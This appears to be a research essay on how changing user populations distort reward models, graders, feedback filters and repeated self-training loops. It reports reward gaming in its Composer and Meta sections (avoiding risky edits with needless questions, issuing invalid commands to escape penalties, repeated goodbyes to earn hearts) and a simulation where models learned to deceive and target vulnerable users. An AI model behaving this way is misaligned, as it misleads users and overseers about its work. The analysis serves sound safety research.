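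Test sets often contain a much larger share of bad cases than live traffic does. Failures made up about 54% of Netflix's benchmark because Kong and colleagues wanted enough of them to measure and tune the graders, but failures were much rarer among the texts the system produced. On a set with that proportion, 99% of the invented classifier's flags would be right. Kong and colleagues therefore measure the grader's success on good and bad cases separately. A team can combine those two rates with the current share of bad traffic to estimate what share of flags are right, provided the rates still hold. The rates may change if the new good requests look more like bad ones than the old good requests did.

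### Unfamiliar requests and unfamiliar answers

A criterion can also become less accurate within a group. A reward model learns whatever features predicted the reviewers' choices in its training data, and those features may not predict good answers elsewhere. For example, if most training requests were for technical explanations, longer answers may usually have been better, and the reward model may have learned to favour length. It would then overrate a long reply to someone who has just lost a parent, and reviewers' choices on technical requests could not have corrected that error.

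Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey reward models for tasks such as mathematics and coding. They conclude that a reward model's accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, especially if the model outputs a score without first writing a critique. They also warn that accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how useful a reward model is for training.

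Model graders have the same problem. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call it "judge drift" when an unchanged grader agrees less with the intended human standard as the cases change. They tested graders on German–English shopping conversations, changed the distribution of human scores partway through, and found that repeatedly revising the grader's instructions could restore its performance. No revision method or schedule worked best everywhere. The experiment also had human ratings for every turn of the conversation, while a real company would have far fewer and would get them later.

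Developers usually train a reward model on answers from an early version of the language model, then use it to train that model further. As the language model changes, it can start writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from, even if users' requests stay the same. The reward model's scores may keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

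Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct for this without collecting new judgments. They train the language model for a while, pause, retrain the reward model on the old pairs of answers with new weights, and continue. Each pair's weight depends on how likely the current model is to write those answers, compared with the original model. For answers A and B to the same request, it is

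w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)],

where π(A) is the probability that a model writes A. If the current model is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times as much. The retrained reward model therefore concentrates on the kinds of answer it now has to score.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, this weighting produces the most accurate reward model available for the current answers. Without it, the reward model generally stays less accurate than it could be, however much old data the developer has. Their guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, because a few pairs can then dominate the result.

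In the experiments, a separate reward model, rather than people, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. On a task of summarising forum posts, a small model, Pythia 1B, beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time after three stages of training with a reweighted reward model. Gains on short chatbot requests were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% with Qwen 2.5. The summarising result also held when GPT‑4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, but no person judged any of the answers.

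Much of the improvement may have come from a change to the training penalty rather than from reweighting. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for moving too far from the original model, but Ackermann and colleagues measured distance from the latest stage instead. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty alone gave about two-thirds of the gain. Large weights make training unstable, so the researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of a million into about 1.014. The experiments therefore show that the full method works better than ordinary training, but they give only limited support to the theory behind the weights.

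The method requires the original model's probability for every answer in the training data. A developer that has kept the original model can compute these probabilities, but one whose pairs come from several old versions, or from another company's model, may not be able to. The method also doesn't account for changing users, because it assumes that the mix of requests and people's preferences stay the same, so both cancel out of the formula for w. If the requests have changed, the weights need another factor for how common each request has become, and no weights can correct for a target shift.

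### Languages and cultures

Language is one of the clearest examples of how a change of users could expose a weakness in a criterion, because most of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models still did worse in other languages than in English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that the 50 best reward models it tested were more accurate, and performed more alike, in widely used languages such as English and Chinese than in Thai or Vietnamese.

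*CroCo* (2026) found that two recent models beat the baselines from an earlier benchmark covering 23 languages besides English, though this does not show that they have closed the gap with English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested graders that judge answers about images in 25 languages. GPT‑5 picked the better answer 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Some cheaper models did much worse, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 40.8% on average, but their results varied only modestly between languages, so a grader with similar scores across languages can still be a poor choice in all of them.

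These figures come from comparing pairs of answers, which can hide inflated scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave reward models and model graders the same material in 23 languages and found that they tended to give higher scores in languages with less training data. If both answers in a pair gain the same amount, the grader's choice between them stays correct. But the inflation can change which answers pass a fixed threshold, such as the one in Meta's loop. If the threshold is 7.2, an answer that scores 7.0 in English and 7.4 in translation is rejected in English but enters the training set in the other language. As speakers of that language became more common, more mediocre answers would enter the training set, and a test on pairs would not detect the problem. A team with users in many languages should therefore compare average scores on translated versions of the same anchors,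 as well as accuracy on pairs.

All of these are benchmark tests of a criterion at one moment. They show where a change of users could do harm, but none tracks a deployed model as its users' languages change.

### Reviewers who change their minds

One objection to this procedure is that the reviewers' standards can also change. Shankar and colleagues saw this happen, and called it "criteria drift", when they watched nine professionals build graders for a language model. For most of them, the model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Some participants wanted to add new criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant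 twice gave a bad mark to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing that the output was bad.

The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour, but later work in other settings is consistent with its findings. At Netflix, when the weekly review keeps finding the same problem, experts revise the guidelines for both the human raters and the graders. Careful reviewers can also differ from the start. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, two researchers independently marked the same ten exams using the same rubric, and the one who had developed it was stricter.

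If reviewers become stricter, agreement on fresh cases can fall even if the criterion is as good as before. A team can detect this by mixing some old anchor cases into each batch of fresh ones and hiding the earlier verdicts so that reviewers don't repeat them. Some reviewers should also judge a few cases twice within the same week, because people are never perfectly consistent. *RubricCraft* (2026) takes the same precaution with model graders, grading each output three times and reporting how often the verdict changes.

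Suppose a grader's agreement with reviewers on fresh cases falls from 85% to 74% in a year. The grader hasn't changed, and it still matches the original verdicts on 85% of the old anchors. Today's reviewers match those verdicts on only 80% of the anchors. They repeat their own verdicts 92% of the time within a week, so ordinary inconsistency doesn't fully explain the difference, and their standards have moved. If the grader matches their new verdicts on 74% of the anchors, the change in the reviewers could explain the whole fall on fresh cases. If it matches them on 85%, the cause is more likely to be in the fresh requests or answers.

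Re-judging shows that the standard has moved, but not which standard is right. The world may have changed, as when the price of a stamp goes up, leaving the old verdicts out of date. A frozen grader would then still match the frozen verdicts, and both would be wrong, so Li recommends refreshing the anchors from time to time. Alternatively, the designers may have revised the guidelines on purpose, or new reviewers may have misunderstood them. The best way to tell is to read the cases where the verdict changed, together with the reviewers' reasons. Netflix's raters write down a reason whenever they fail a text, which makes this much easier.

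The same check protects against a weakness in Netflix's alarm, which sets a lower bar for the grader when the human raters disagree more. That is sensible when the week's cases are hard, but careless raters would also disagree more, and the grader could then pass more easily just when the human verdicts were least reliable. On old anchors, carelessness would cause scattered changes in both directions, whereas a new standard would tend to move similar cases the same way.

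When the designers accept a new standard, the team should have reviewers judge the whole anchor set again and keep both sets of verdicts. The team can then report agreement under both standards for at least one round, so that nobody mistakes the revision for a change in the criterion.

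## Choosing which interactions enter training

A criterion can pass every check on an anchor set and still lead to a badly trained model, because its effect depends on the interactions it is applied to. The developer has to decide which user reactions count as approval and which interactions to leave out. The effects of both decisions depend on how users behave, so a change in the user population can alter the training data even when the developer's rules stay the same.

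### Buttons and accepted code

Ratings are the simplest signal, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Han and colleagues at Meta chose heart reactions over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with people continuing to use the product. They compared the reactions people gave on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. People whose share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who like the product may give more hearts, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

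Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average scores from the reward model trained on hearts tracked the change in hearts that each version brought, with a correlation of 0.95. But when Han and colleagues gave the score a large weight in training, the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason. Hearts rose by 28% in a live test, from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million answers, while the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" went from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it every turn. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages with "bye" in the training data had been twice as likely as average to get one. With a third of that weight on hearts, they rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by 4%, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

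Programming tools can use a signal that nearly every user gives. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the feature on these choices, using traffic of over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

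0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The company reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer.

A fixed threshold like this can select different suggestions when the users change. Suppose experienced programmers accept a certain kind of sloppy suggestion 20% of the time and beginners accept it 40% of the time. Training discourages such suggestions while beginners are less than a quarter of users, because average acceptance is below 25%, and encourages them once beginners are more than a quarter. Experienced programmers would then see more sloppy suggestions too, unless the model could tell the two groups apart from their code.

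### What people write next

Many people who never click a rating button still give a chatbot feedback in their messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled this feedback in 109 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

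Liu and colleagues scored users' requests on qualities such as specificity and complexity. Requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones in the WildChat collection (0.33 against 0.31), but much lower in the LMSYS collection (0.18 against 0.31). Many of the LMSYS users who gave praise were trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and praised it to encourage harmful answers. If people like them joined a service whose training filter kept praised answers, the same filter would start admitting harmful ones.

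Finding the feedback automatically is also hard. GPT‑4o mini was right only 55% of the time when it labeled every message in a conversation as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

Training on this feedback gave mixed results. When the researchers pushed Vicuna, a small open model, towards praised LMSYS answers and away from criticised ones, its score didn't change on a benchmark of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a set of harder questions from real users. They also had GPT‑4o mini rewrite criticised answers to address the user's complaint, then trained models on the new versions. These models usually scored higher on the short questions than models trained on answers GPT‑4o mini had written from scratch, but lower on WildBench in every comparison.

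Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, had more success with complaints. They used a set of WildChat conversations, of which GPT‑4 had labelled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and only 5% satisfaction. For each answer a user disliked, the current model wrote a new one after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training then made the new answer more likely relative to the old one, and the updated model wrote the next set of replacements. With about 4,000 examples, two rounds raised a small Qwen model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.1. SPIN, which trained the model to imitate the answers users had liked, lowered the score to 37.9 with a similar amount of data.

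These rounds reused a fixed log, so no user talked to the updated model. WildBench also draws its questions from WildChat, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would perform with a different population. The method doesn't check whether a complaint was justified, so if a user objects to a candid answer and the new answer gives in, training treats the new answer as an improvement.

### Who gives feedback

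People who rate answers are an unrepresentative sample of users. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy people, but 1% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 40%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites similar gaps of 40 to 50 percentage points between average ratings and true quality.

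One proposed correction estimates, for each topic, how often people leave feedback and how often that feedback is positive. It then weights each topic by its share of all interactions. The test used simulated feedback with known biases, so the method's performance on real raters is uncertain. Weighting can correct for lonely people rating more often than programmers, but it can't by itself show what programmers who left no rating thought. To learn that, a developer could ask a random sample of users for a rating, or have reviewers judge a random sample of unrated answers.

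The mix of raters can change even if the users stay the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs or to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. The share of interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't explain all of the increase.

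One of several proposed explanations is that better models give people fewer basic mistakes to complain about. If 60 of every 100 ratings were about failed coding tasks and 40 about personal conversations, halving the coding complaints would raise the personal share from 40% to 57%. A reward model trained on the ratings would then get a larger share of its data from personal conversations, even though nobody had changed what they used the chatbot for.

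Some people also leave the sample because of how the model behaves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Conversation ratings would then come increasingly from people who don't mind being flattered. A few determined users can also have disproportionate influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to make a model give false information to other users.

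### Cursor's Composer

The most detailed public example of training filters going wrong in a fast update loop comes from Composer, Cursor's coding model, which can read files, run commands and edit code under a programmer's supervision. According to Jackson and colleagues, each round starts with collecting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it shows no serious decline on the company's tests. Each round takes about five hours.

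The company moves this quickly so that it can train each version almost entirely on that version's own behaviour. Data from an older version would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor reports that with its Composer 1.5 model, edits that stay in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Part of the reward comes from the model's edits, so the first figure may measure something close to what training was rewarding.

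A higher survival rate for edits can also be misleading. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, and its edits survive for 90% of the 60 easy ones and half of the 40 risky ones. If it attempts them all, 74 edits survive, a rate of 74%. If it avoids the risky ones, the rate rises to 90%, but only 54 edits survive. Composer began to do something similar.

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Cursor did want questions when a request was unclear, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized. Showing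 nothing was acceptable with Tab because the programmer could keep typing, but a Composer user has asked for something to be done.

The other fault came from a training filter. Composer uses tools by issuing commands in a set format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Discarding an example has no direct effect on how likely the model is to repeat the behaviour in it, but on a hard task most attempts with valid commands fail, and training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to one, invalid commands gain some of the probability that the valid attempts lose. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid commands and counting them as negative. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they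 discovered the fault.

They argue that gaming the reward is harder when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats raises its score, but real people trying to get work done are less forgiving, and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. Their two examples give this limited support. The broken commands may well have annoyed users, but the filter discarded those interactions before any annoyance could count. The reward kept favouring the needless questions, which the company caught by monitoring how often the model edited. At Meta, real users gave more hearts to the model that kept saying goodbye, and it was the researchers who spotted the habit.

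Developers can also catch gaming in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which a later model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, without involving users. Real users are much better at catching faults that visibly get in their way, such as broken code, than faults that are hidden or pleasant.

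### When users reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated a loop with faults of both kinds. They started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which marked some conversations as especially good or bad. The researchers trained it on these conversations using KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. The updated model then held the next round of conversations. They ran this loop in four settings, repeating it until approval stopped rising.

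| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
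| Politics | Asks about an issue in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy talk. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only a small share of such users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The rest seemed independent and gave better feedback. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved properly with everyone else. The effect didn't depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

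A model that can tell its users apart has no switching point, as in the earlier chatbot example. It can gain approval from the 2% without losing any from the 98%, so even a small group of newcomers could teach it something harmful while the averages hardly changed.

Williams and colleagues then used GPT‑4o mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the filtered conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with invalid commands. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. Software can easily recognise an invalid command, but a model that judges harm makes mistakes that training can exploit.

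In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather, and the judge often passed these conversations. In therapy talk and politics, the judge detected much of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed. At Meta, users rarely gave a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores to some correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the reward model's training data, but saw only a marginal improvement and relied on a separate safety score instead.

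Adding ordinary safety data didn't solve the problem in the simulation. It reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only a little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the added safety data.

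The simulated users are the main weakness of this study. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because its users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful action. The results were similar with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights, so they weren't limited to one small model. However, all of these models are now old.

Later evidence from real ratings supports the study's assumption that people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's words or judgments in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations.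 This suggests that users give lower ratings when they recognise harm. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the data don't include the same people's ratings of a more careful answer.

A carefully trained reward model seems to share this bias less than raw ratings do. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They selected among the answers using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. Choosing training interactions with such a model wouldn't necessarily make the problem worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

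None of this shows a deployed model learning to single out a vulnerable minority. The closest comparison from a real product is the model Meta trained on heart reactions. Its visible changes were a more cheerful tone and conversations that ended too soon. Meta also trained it on separate scores for helpfulness and safety, while the basic loop in the simulation rewarded only user approval.

### Traits that pass through a filter

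Even a filter that caught every harmful sentence might let some influences through. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and separators. After training on the remaining number lists, a "student" model was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

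Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. In an update loop, the two will often share a base model, since each version usually descends from the one whose answers it trains on. In principle, a fault in one version could therefore reach the next through harmless-looking answers, and reading the training data wouldn't reveal it.

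The effect was fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Transmission was usually strongest when this added set was of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one experiment, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. When the student had the same system prompt as in training, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, 12.9% did, not far above the 8.9% before training.

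Developers who retrain all the weights therefore have less reason to worry, at least judging by experiments on small open models. A developer that uses LoRA and keeps the same system prompt in training and in the live product would be closer to the conditions in which the effect was strong. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

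## Working out where repeated selection leads

A fault that slips through a training filter once may do little harm, but in an update loop the next model's answers go through the same filter again. To isolate the effect of repetition, suppose that the users, their requests and their preferences stay the same from round to round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes that case mathematically. Its motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures and let the user pick one to enlarge. Many of the chosen pictures have ended up in public datasets, which developers can use to train later models.

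### The rule for one round

In each round, the model writes K candidate answers, a user picks one, and the developer trains the next model only on the answers that users picked. Every possible answer x has a fixed score r(x). The chance that the user picks x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K candidates. With two candidates, this is the formula that reward models use to predict a reviewer's choice. If the next model reproduces the picked answers exactly, then

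p_next(x) = p_now(x) × H(x),

where p(x) is the probability that a model writes x. The multiplier H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins when the other candidates come from the current model. If x wins more than its fair share, H(x) is above 1 and x becomes more common. H(x) can never exceed K, so with two candidates no answer can more than double its probability in one round. As the number of candidates grows, the multiplier approaches

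H(x) = e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current model's answers).

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance among the current model's answers. The average therefore rises fastest when the answers differ widely in score, and it stops rising only when they all score the same. By then the model has lost most of its variety, because it gives only the answers that tie for the highest score, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

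Even an answer that scores slightly below the best eventually disappears, but this can take many rounds. Suppose two answers start out equally common and users choose among many candidates. If one scores a full point higher, it becomes a hundred times as common as the other within five rounds, but if it scores only a hundredth of a point higher, this takes about 460 rounds.

The researchers also ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500 using a simulated choice that favoured pictures a classifier scored as likely to show an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, aeroplanes displaced the other nine classes.

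### Why small steps add up

Reward training usually limits how far the model can move by maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed from those of the starting model p₀. The best solution gives each answer x, with score r(x), a probability proportional to p₀(x)e^(r(x)/β). Applying the many-candidate rule t times gives a probability proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)), which is the same when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection are therefore equivalent to a single round of reward training with β = 0.1.

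The same thing happens if the developer uses reinforcement learning in every round and penalizes KL divergence from the latest version. In the ideal case, t rounds with penalty strength β produce the same model as a single round with strength β/t. Each version can stay close to the previous one while the model moves steadily away from the original.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some kind of request are agreeable and the rest are candid, and agreeable answers score 0.2 higher. In a direct comparison, users would pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time. When the selection is made from many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The odds start at 1 to 9, so they become even after about 11 rounds (ln 9 / 0.2).

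With two candidates, selection has an effect only when the pair contains one answer of each kind. If a is the share of agreeable answers, it becomes

a + 0.0997 × a(1 − a)

in the next round. The share reaches 48.6% after 22 rounds and 51.1% after 23, so the change takes about twice as long. The first round moves it only from 10% to 10.9%, which a test before release could easily miss. At OpenAI's pace with GPT‑4o, 22 rounds would take more than four years. At Cursor's, they would take less than five days, although such short rounds would probably select less strongly.

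### Reference data

Reference data consists of training examples from a fixed source outside the loop, which the developer mixes in at every round. If it makes up a share α of the training set, the rule becomes

p_next(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × p_now(x) × H(x).

Suppose the reference data in the example contains 10% agreeable answers, like the original model. Selection pushes the share up and the reference data pulls it back. With two candidates, the two balance when

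α(a − 0.1) = (1 − α) × 0.0997 × a(1 − a).

The table gives the share of agreeable answers at which the model settles.

| Reference data in each round | Two candidates | Many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 95% |
| 5% | 57% | 76% |
| 10% | 28% | 54% |
| 50% | 11% | 12% |

A token amount of reference data does little to limit agreeable answers. While they are rare, selection between two candidates increases their share by nearly 10% of its current value each round, so reference data has to replace about 10% of answers each round to hold them back. A stronger preference for agreeable answers requires more reference data. If they led by a full point instead of 0.2, they would still reach 79% with two candidates and 10% reference data.

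Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results about such mixtures when the loop starts from the reference model. The average of e^r stays above its starting value, so the model still improves by the users' standard, and the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds a fixed limit. The second guarantee requires reference data to make up more than 1 − 1/K of the training set, which is over half with two candidates and over three-quarters with four. None of the mixtures in the table meets that condition. The example still settles because it has only two kinds of answer, and the share of each always moves in one direction towards the balance point.

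Reference data keeps the model near the reference, whether or not the reference is good. If half the reference answers were agreeable, the data would keep the model's share of agreeable answers above 50%. After a target shift, the data would keep reintroducing answers that used to be right.

### Users who disagree

So far, all users have given the same answer the same score. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term to each score to represent differences between people and each person's inconsistency. Without reference data, the loop still ends with only the top answers, but when there are many candidates, these are now the answers with the highest average of e^score over all users.

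Averaging exponentials favours answers that some people love. Suppose everyone scores candid answers at 0, while half the users score agreeable answers at +1 and half at −1. The average score is 0 for both, but the average of e^score is 1 for candid answers and (2.72 + 0.37)/2, or 1.54, for agreeable ones, so the agreeable answers take over. Zhao and colleagues' proof for a limited number of candidates doesn't cover this example because it requires the random term to follow the same distribution for every answer, which rules out users who differ systematically about one kind of answer.

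They also prove that, without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can completely change where the loop ends. If either agreeable or candid answers lead by 0.01, they eventually take over. A slight change in who the users are could therefore reverse the final result, though with such a small lead the loop would need hundreds of rounds to reach it.

Enough reference data removes this sensitivity. With two candidates and 60% reference data, changing any or all of the scores by up to 0.1 shifts the mix of answers by at most 10 percentage points, however many rounds follow. This guarantee also requires a reference share above 1 − 1/K. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop always settles when the share is smaller.

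The random terms in this theory are independent for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one person judges the whole set, and the outcome can be very different. Users belong to two groups that score answers differently, and the first group makes a fraction q of the choices. Its members always pick something, so they supply a fraction q of the training data however rare their favourite answers have become. If each group scores the other's favourites much lower than its own, and answers that are neither group's favourite become rarer in every round, the model settles near a mix with a fraction q of answers for the first group and the rest for the second, even without reference data.

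This protects a minority only if the gap between the groups is large. In the simplest case, there are only two answers and many candidates, and each group scores its favourite answer d points above the other answer. Under the update rule, both answers survive only if the smaller group makes more than 1/(1 + e^d) of the choices. If d is 3, that threshold is about 5%, and a 70–30 split of users leads to a 72–28 split of answers. If d is 0.2, the threshold is 45%. Then, if one group grew from 44% to 56% of users, the loop would switch from eliminating that group's favourite answer to eliminating the other group's.

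This adds a second kind of switching point to the earlier example of the chatbot whose users ask for work help or advice. The model's mix of answers changes gradually with its users when preferences are strong, but when preferences are weak, a modest change in the user population can reverse the long-run result, even though it would barely affect selection in any single round.

An earlier paper, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025), considers a loop in which both the developer and the public select answers. The developer filters a model's outputs before training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. If the two share some or all of their favourites, only the shared ones survive, so answers that are favourites of just one side disappear. If they share none, only the developer's favourites can survive, and the public's choices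 determine which of them do.

The developer's advantage in the last case depends on the paper's choice to fit each new model to the developer's selection. Suppose instead that every answer had to pass both selections before entering the next training set. With many candidates, the two multipliers would combine, and the loop would favour the answer with the highest sum of the two scores, even if it was neither side's favourite.

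The paper also proves that when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can do all three of the following: preserve both sides' distinctive favourites, give the two sides equal influence, and end in the same place whatever model it started from.

### Where real models depart from the theory

These theorems assume that each new model matches the distribution of selected answers exactly, as if the developer had unlimited data and a model that could represent any distribution. Real training sets are finite, so rare answers can disappear by chance. An answer that makes up 1% of the selected material has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. Real models also forget, an effect that Falahati and colleagues say their 2025 analysis leaves out.

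Exact retraining also means that making one answer more or less likely affects others only by taking probability from them or giving it back. Zhao and colleagues note that their results apply separately to each prompt, so in theory a loop could make answers about relationships more agreeable and leave code reviews unchanged. But a language model uses the same weights for both, so a habit learned on one kind of request can spread to another.

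For the same reason, new behaviour may appear sooner than the theory predicts. Selection alone can only make existing answers more or less common. With many candidates and a 0.2-point advantage, a behaviour that starts in one answer in a million would need about 69 rounds to reach half of all answers. A language model may need fewer rounds because training on similar behaviour can also make the rare behaviour more likely.

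Most of this work also assumes that users' preferences and requests stay fixed, although *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change as users see the model's output. Companies also interrupt the loop by combining several scores, adding outside data, holding back versions that fail tests and changing the criterion when they notice a problem. The theorems are therefore more useful for working out which way a fixed criterion pushes a model, and what weakens that push, than for predicting how many updates a real model will take to change.

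### When the score and real quality part ways

In the theory, the score r measures what users actually prefer. In most update loops, r is a reward model's estimate of those preferences, so repeated selection also increases whatever the reward model overrates and can end in overoptimisation. Running t rounds against a fixed reward model has the same effect as running one round with the restraint loosened by a factor of t, so a developer can overoptimise by repeating an update that was harmless the first time.

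Gao, Schulman and Hilton first studied the problem systematically in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. This let them train a language model against a small reward model and check the gold score at every stage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the gold score improves for a while, then often falls while the small model's score continues to rise. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem without eliminating it.

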